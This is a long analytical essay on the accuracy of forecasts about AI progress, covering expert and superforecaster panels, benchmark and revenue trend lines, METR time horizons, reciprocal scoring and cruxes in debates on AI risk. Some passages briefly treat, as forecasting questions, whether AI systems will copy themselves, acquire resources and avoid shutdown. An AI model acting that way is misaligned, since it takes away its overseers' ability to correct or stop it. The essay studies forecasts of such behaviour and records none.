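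On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge developed it with Claude and that groups from the Lean community certified it the next day. At the old rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of another in the 73 days after the Navier–Stokes solution was less than 1%.

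Even so, LEAP's question for 2027 could resolve "no". A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. To count as substantial, the AI's part must be original and important, and a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the solution probably couldn't have included it without AI.

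This rule doesn't require the Clay Institute to award a prize, so panellists who gave low probabilities for 2027 because of the two-year wait for an award were probably answering a stricter question than the one they were asked. But the institute might wait until its own process is over before saying that a problem is solved. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), that process includes general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him as saying of the prize, "We haven't decided."

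A forecaster who gave 10% will have a squared error of 0.81 if the institute resolves the question "yes" and 0.01 if it resolves "no". This one decision could considerably change a ranking of forecasters, even though everyone agrees about what the AI systems did.

LEAP's large errors on mathematics are weak evidence about generalists in particular, because experts made them too. Some panellists were doubtful partly because AI solved less than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was solving 88% of a revised version of that tier. Another panellist quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the prize problems.

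Murphy and colleagues also checked whether general forecasting skill predicted people's AI forecasts. Among members of the public who had accuracy scores from the institute's earlier studies, those with better scores tended to expect slower progress on the Millennium problems, self-driving taxis and AI-discovered drugs, and faster growth in investment and in the use of AI companions. The correlations were weak, all between −0.2 and 0.27. Choosing a panel from the public by past accuracy would have produced about the same forecasts, and perhaps slightly worse ones on mathematics.

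### Why superforecasters were too low

This may be partly because the superforecasters tend to start from base rates, which also kept many panellists' forecasts low on the Millennium question.

Base rates can also predict fast progress, though. The panellist who based a forecast on how quickly earlier benchmarks had gone from low scores to high ones got much closer to the truth. The same evidence was available in 2021. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year. A forecaster who had collected a dozen such cases would have given Minerva's jump a low probability but not a negligible one. The hard part is choosing which past cases to compare with, which takes some knowledge of the field.

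Lack of technical knowledge is a second possible cause, and the Hypermind forecast for MMLU is a good example. Forecasters also need to know the latest results. In the XPT's opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH scores in 2024 was only 55%, and Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. *AI forecasting two years in* suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

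Lack of information was probably not the whole problem, however. The superforecasters debated with experts and read their arguments during the tournament, but still gave the four AI outcomes less than half the experts' average probability. One participant quoted the first year's results from Steinhardt's contest to warn against underestimating progress. The mixed groups covered several subjects, so some superforecasters may have met few people who worked on AI, but others probably heard the case for fast progress and found it unconvincing.

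Steinhardt's own forecasts suggest that practice with probabilities can help people who already know about AI to forecast it. For MATH in 2024, his median of 80.7% was almost the same as the XPT experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, with much more information, the Metaculus community gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed Steinhardt's 95th percentile, a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts', and a 25% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters'. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should be exceeded 5% of the time, so Steinhardt was close. He thought this was mainly because he had practised calibration, and that novices rarely make their ranges wide enough. He concluded that experts could forecast well with a little training and the right incentives, which is close to Ruhl's argument for putting specialists through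 forecasting contests.

Superforecasters may also have adjusted since 2022. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. In summer 2025 superforecasters most commonly expected AI to rank as a "technology of the decade" by 2040, like credit cards, but nine months later they most commonly expected a "technology of the century", like electricity. Superforecasters stood out in the IARPA tournament partly because they updated often, and this habit seems to have carried over to AI even if the accuracy of their starting estimates did not. It is too early to tell whether they have updated too little or too much.

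### Finding the best AI forecasters

The surest way to avoid the argument about generalists and experts would be to find the individuals who forecast AI best, whatever their background. After LEAP's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and seeing what they believed about other topics. It does not appear to have published a list of them since.

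A list drawn up now might mislead, because AI did better than the typical forecaster expected on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Someone who gave a high number every time would rank near the top without being able to tell one question from another. They would continue to do well while progress beat expectations, but badly if it slowed. To separate skill from optimism, the institute also needs questions on which AI does worse than expected. Steinhardt's contest had one, the test on altered images, where the score was about four points below the forecast.

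It also needs a lot more questions. Suppose experts really are better than superforecasters on AI by 0.03 on the Brier score, and that the difference between the two groups' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25. To be reasonably sure that the average difference isn't zero, it should be at least twice its standard error, which requires

N ≥ (2 × 0.25 / 0.03)² ≈ 280 independent questions

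At five or six questions a month, LEAP would ask roughly 200 in its first three years, many of which can't resolve until 2030 or later. Questions about different mathematics benchmarks also tend to resolve the same way, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. LEAP could take many years to detect a difference of this size.

Questions on which experts and superforecasters strongly disagree will help more than most in comparing them. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US ride-hailing trips, about 0.27% in late 2024, would use vehicles that need no human driver, at least in some conditions. The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, and the median superforecaster 2% and 8%. The share depends on regulation, weather and factory output as well as software, so the answer won't just repeat the results on mathematics and coding. In the XPT, superforecasters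 gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

A good test of individual skill would copy the second year of the IARPA tournament. The institute could pick the top forecasters on one year's AI questions and check whether they still led on new questions the next year, especially in areas of AI where they had not been tested. If they fell back to the average, their first-year lead was mostly due to luck or a consistent tendency to predict fast progress.

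Finding out why superforecasters and AI researchers differ would require an experiment. A randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters could get regular technical briefings on AI, and a randomly chosen half of a group of AI researchers could get the hour of probability training that worked in the IARPA tournament. If the briefings closed the gap, superforecasters had mainly lacked information. If the training helped the AI researchers more, it would make sense to start with people who know AI and teach them to forecast.

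## Does judgement improve on a trend line?

Anyone with a few past measurements and a calculator can extend a trend line at almost no cost, while LEAP pays hundreds of people for their time. Individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat trend lines across all subjects. AI is an interesting subject on which to repeat the test because several measures of its progress have grown at fairly steady rates for years.

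### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The yearly survey that Lifland helps to run is a good short-range test because all its questions resolved at the end of 2025. AI Digest (2025), the website that hosted it, recruited people through X, its mailing list and its own networks. Of the 421 respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey therefore shows how junior AI specialists with short timelines forecast, but provides little evidence about senior researchers or trained generalists.

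Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for five benchmarks with the actual results. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
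| Cybench | Tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, while repeating the opening scores would have been off by 40. Epoch did not score a trend line on the same questions, but respondents' explanations for their RE-Bench forecasts offer a hint. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the result, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Their forecasts still differed, apparently because they had extrapolated from different data.

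The good result on FrontierMath is largely due to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. That was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. According to Lifland, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the o3 announcement, so most of them had seen the jump.

The largest error was on Cybench. AI Digest had told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the figure they were given. If respondents had added 27 points to the correct figure, the median would have been 72% and the error would have halved. Epoch attributes much of the remaining error to poor reasons for forecasting a low score. Some respondents wrote about how hard the tasks were instead of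 looking at how fast scores had risen. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, but Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted (82%).

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, which AI Digest did not count because it understood the figure to be the best of five attempts. Some also argued that scores usually climb quickly to about 90% once they pass the middle of the scale. But Epoch found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median respondent had expected from a single model.

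Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise for autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself or avoid shutdown. Respondents gave only 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so the 40% forecast for it could not be scored.

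The Brier score for the other three questions is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Judgement added nothing here, where there was no series of past ratings to extend, though three questions are very little evidence. Respondents underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training create a weapon.

Survey respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% at the time. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to bring a surge of public attention.

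People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the survey as those who expected it later.

### A trend line for revenue

Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

AI Digest had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, which makes $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives

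$6.4 billion × 3 = $19.2 billion

This is closer, but still more than $11 billion too low, because revenue actually grew 4.75 times.

The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure respondents saw. The true starting point was 1.36 times that figure, and true growth was 1.40 times what they assumed. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated data contributed almost as much to the error as the underestimate of growth.

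Extrapolating each company's revenue separately would also have helped. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4 times in the year to December 2024. Anthropic's had grown from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, or about 5.8 times a year. Another year at those rates gives $18.9 billion and $5.2 billion, for a total of $24.1 billion. Separate trends do better than a combined one because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. This calculation uses year-end figures that respondents didn't have, but anyone could have treated the companies separately.

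Ajeya Cotra made the same mistake as the crowd, forecasting about $17 billion. She also misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, but doubts this mattered, since she only multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. She forecast too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has a longer record, and people have disagreed about how good it is. In 2023 a critic argued that the site's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were close to chance, with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only some of the questions. On all 64 that had resolved, the community's median scored 0.207. The site's own combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

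A score of 0.237 is 5% better than the score from answering 50% every time, and 0.207 is 17% better. Neither percentage shows how skilled the forecasters were. Even someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on it, so a good forecaster can do little better than 0.207 if most questions are that uncertain. Metaculus simulated a community whose probabilities were exactly right on these 64 questions, and that community scored worse than 0.207 in almost a quarter of the simulations.

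Metaculus scored its community's forecasts on 88 questions with numerical answers, using a measure that works like the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, clearly better than the 0.172 for spreading probability evenly across the permitted range. But an even spread uses no past data, so beating it doesn't show that judgement improves on a trend line.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability would have. The average log score was 0.701 (higher is better), compared with 2.17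 for numerical questions across the site. In an earlier contest, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions, which may have been easier.

When the tournament's median forecast was too high, the outcome usually fell below even the forecasters' 10th percentile. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all. One tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the chips that AI needs. Another counted new papers over about six months, a number that may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

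### When will AI complete eight-hour tasks?

LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks allows a direct comparison with a trend line. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked it in April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record, which would mean reaching eight hours in August 2027, and 130.8 days since 2023, which would mean March 2027. Those doubling times are for 50% success, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a very similar trend at 80%.

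The panel gave much later dates. The last column of the table shows the doubling time that would bring the horizon to eight hours in the middle of the year each group named.

| Forecast | Date for eight hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster trend | February 2027 | 4 months |
| Slower trend | September 2027 | 7 months |
| Median superforecaster | 2028 | 11 months |
| Median expert | 2030 | 21 months |
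| Median member of the public | 2037 | 56 months |

The same people's forecasts of the best horizon at the end of 2026 were much closer to the trend. The experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 both imply a doubling about every seven months. But going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, or one every 34 months. Together, the experts' medians imply that the old trend would continue until the end of 2026 and then slow almost fivefold.

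Some experts probably extended the trend to answer the short-run question and chose a year that felt reasonable for the other. A forecaster who had counted the doublings would have noticed that the two answers conflicted. A slowdown was possible, and the two medians may belong to different people, but it would be odd for so many experts to expect a slowdown to start just after the date in the short-run question.

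The short-run forecasts soon looked too low as well, because the Mythos preview raised the record to 3.1 hours on 8 May. If the horizon kept doubling every 197 days, it would reach 7.1 hours by the end of 2026, or 10.9 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Records come in jumps and the latest one may be partly luck, so these projections could be somewhat high. But the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have been right only if progress had nearly stopped for the rest of the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of public models, reports that progress did not stop.

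### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions won't resolve until 31 December, and AI Digest does not appear to have published the median forecasts. However, other people made forecasts on some of the same subjects.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a prediction market on a question taken from the survey. In March, traders gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months and a 5% chance that it would be over seven. A month later, LEAP's panel forecast growth at roughly one doubling every seven months. Both groups had the same public data, so they must have disagreed about how much weight to give the last two years.

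In January, Cotra published her forecasts for the end of 2026. For three of them, we can work out what a simple trend would have predicted.

| Quantity | Trend | Cotra's median | Known by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 50% success | Just under 20 hours | 24 hours | Too long to measure reliably |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169.5 | 169 | 166 |
| FrontierMath, first three tiers | About 85% | About 80% | 94%, on a revised version |

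The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one number. The leading model scored 154 in January, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the top score would reach 165 in mid-September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then, and Jaeho Lee gives its score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Cotra's forecast had followed the trend almost exactly and was close to the actual score.

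For FrontierMath, she calculated that an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85%, then lowered her forecast because progress usually slows as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. The adjustment is sensible in general, but this time it moved her forecast further from the result. The revision of the benchmark accounts for some of the difference.

On time horizons, she adjusted upward from just under 20 hours to 24, which was the right direction but not far enough. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

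### Breaks, ceilings and questions without a series

These results favour starting from the trend line and departing from it only for a specific reason that past data can't reflect, such as a model announced last week or a known limit on a benchmark. Forecasts based on a general impression that progress must soon slow down, or is about to take off, have done badly.

Ryan Greenblatt finished second in the 2025 survey, but he has misjudged changes in the trend in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling in about 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no great jump. According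 to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, argued that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because the share of computing power that AI companies devote to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, could not keep rising so fast. The record 80% time horizon doubled in May, though the argument may still prove right about 2027.

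Information from inside a company can help more than good judgement about public data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from a step up at Mythos. The Epoch index's straight line supports this. An outsider could therefore have been right to follow the public trend and still missed the acceleration.

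The acceleration is uncertain. METR thought the new pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

Ceilings on a benchmark are easier to spot than breaks in a trend, if the forecaster knows how the benchmark works. The average of the highest possible scores on RE-Bench's seven problems is 1.82, but some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast higher scores. METR's time horizon also has a ceiling. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate how long the others would take.

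In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. One measurement with a range this wide can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down. A forecaster can extend the trend line past 16 hours, but METR would need longer tasks before anyone could check the forecast.

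Forecasters have to use judgement to choose which series to extend, because no formula can make that choice. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. Real work often depends on other people, earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures performance on tasks closer to real work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Across the company's tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

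If the log odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks kept rising at the same rate, agents would reach 80% around September 2027. Two measurements are very weak evidence of a trend, and Naam found that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success had grown slowly since June. But a few years of this data would be more useful than a longer run of benchmark scores for forecasting when AI could do most of a laboratory's research. The AI Futures Project made a similar choice in August when it gave its uplift method the most weight. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder than what revenue or time horizon would.

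Some questions have no data series to extrapolate, so judgement is the only method available. In January Cotra listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. They included organising a wedding for 100 guests, making a short film good enough for a festival, and writing a mathematics paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could accept. The prediction about mathematics looks doubtful now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

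## Can distant AI forecasts be checked before their dates?

For decades, nobody will be able to score a forecast of AGI in 2050 or of a catastrophe by 2100. Short-run accuracy is not an obvious substitute, because the most accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were no more or less worried about catastrophe than the rest. To hold forecasters to account in other ways, researchers have paid them to predict one another's answers, looked for nearer events that should change a distant forecast, and asked what would follow if AI became highly capable.

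### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting strong forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organiser can pay as soon as everyone has answered. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard at being accurate, their best way to predict its median is to work out the most accurate forecast themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

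Forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all say zero, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The proposed remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be diligent, so that the others have to do the work to match that person's answer.

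In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. The ten questions covered topics such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices, and all resolved on 30 June. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. In a second group, the prizes went to the people whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in a third, to people drawn at random. The table shows median errors on a scale where the random-prize group's average is 0 and lower is better.

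| Group | Error, central forecast | Error, five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central forecasts and slightly worse for the full set of percentiles. But the test was favourable because the superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for accuracy, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to be accurate too. Nobody in either group can win such a prize on a question about AGI.

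A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or packages of policies would affect US deaths from COVID. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations still look sensible in hindsight. That is encouraging, although the method rewards teams for agreeing.

The researchers' own model shows how it could reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. If both penalties are squared errors, then

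Best answer = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40%, and expects the others to say 10%, should answer 25% if the two weights are equal. If the organiser triples the prize, π also triples and the best answer falls to 17.5%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no reason to expect others to differ from them, but people with unusual views about AI usually know their views are unusual.

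Private information raises a similar problem. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. For a confidential result inside an AI company, each person's chance might be 0.1%. The other team would then miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who knew about it would score better by ignoring it.

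Scoring one group's forecasts against another's also cannot detect a mistake that both groups make. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts thought AI was unlikely to win an early gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' squared error was 0.95 against the actual outcome, but it would have been only 0.004 against the experts' forecast.

Reciprocal scores may be more useful for finding promising forecasters. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, and comparing their answers with other people's could give an earlier indication. An organisation could then check the forecasters it chose against real outcomes.

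### Forecasting a panel's vote

People can easily mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events, as happened with LEAP's question about rapid progress. The average expert estimated that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, but this was misreported as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, analysed the difference in detail.

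Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, 80% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% will. The expected share is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

This answer is best if the penalty is the squared error, as titotal says it was. If the penalty were the absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. Both answers differ from the 25% chance that the forecaster gives to rapid progress.

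Readers can't infer a panellist's own forecast from an answer of 23% either. One panellist might give that answer because they think rapid progress has a 23% chance and expect the whole panel to recognise whether it happened. Another might give it despite being certain that progress will be slow, because they expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

The institute corrected its report but defended the format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, whereas a vote gives a definite result that researchers can use to score forecasts. Its researchers also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member, and noted that this was a small part of a long report. These are reasonable points, but the question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suggested asking for the probability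 of each scenario and, separately, for the panel's likely verdict. The extra question seems worth the trouble, because it would give researchers both a belief they can report and a forecast they can score.

### LEAP's forecasts for AGI and its impact

LEAP's question about AGI also depends on a future vote. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would probably do so if they did. By the definition given earlier, an affordable AI system would have to outdo top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The standard is fixed at professionals' 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise if people improve.

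The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. If it happens this century, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

People often drop that assumption when they quote the date. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

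Forecasters also have to guess who would be on the panel and how quickly it would recognise AGI. Someone would have to keep LEAP running for decades to settle the question as written.

LEAP's question about how AI will rank among historic technologies by 2040 has a nearer date, but answering it will still require judgement. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank as a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank at the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Over nine months, the public's average expected level rose by only 0.07, much less than the experts' or the superforecasters'.

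Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Even a large shift would show only that people changed their minds, not that the newer forecasts are better. It would be more useful to know in advance what would change their minds.

### Nearer events that should change minds

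Forecasters call a question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's view of a bigger question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. She gives a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one, so

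0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%, which gives x ≈ 15.7%

A sceptic might start at 1% and give the same event a 20% chance. He would move to about 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| The event happens | 28% | 3.4% | 24.6 points |
| It doesn't happen | 15.7% | 0.4% | 15.3 points |

If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the gap between the two forecasters still widens in percentage points. The expected gap is 18.6 points if the worried forecaster is right about the chance of the event, and 17.2 if the sceptic is. Learning whether the event happens would therefore remove only 2% to 10% of their disagreement on average, even though both consider the event important.

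In April and May 2023, the institute looked for such questions through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Members of the two sides held video calls every two weeks to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the best 33.

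The debate changed few minds. The worried group's median chance of existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

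One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

One reason is that a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%. Another is the 70 years between 2030 and 2100. The two sides may also picture different things when they read the same question. A worried person may imagine an AI resisting a government that tries to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that technically counts.

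Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one would. If ten independent answers each removed 5% of the remaining gap, they would remove about 40% in total. But dangerous abilities would probably appear together, so the answers would not be independent and the real total would be lower. The researchers didn't ask about combinations.

Participants would barely change their views on catastrophe if some popular predictions came true, such as US growth averaging more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or AI being able to write academic papers and popular apps by itself. They would learn much more from seeing their peers change their minds. This could be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expect trusted colleagues to change their views only after learning something new.

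The two sides largely agreed that AI would surpass people at most mental work, and much of their dispute was about what capable AI would do and how soon. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, close to the worried group's 40%.

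### Separating the arrival of AI from its effects

In a conditional forecast, people say what they expect if something else happens first. Comparing these forecasts can show whether people disagree about AI's progress or its consequences. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy without assuming a particular rate of AI progress, and again assuming that progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

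| Group | Growth, 2045–2049 | With rapid AI progress | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

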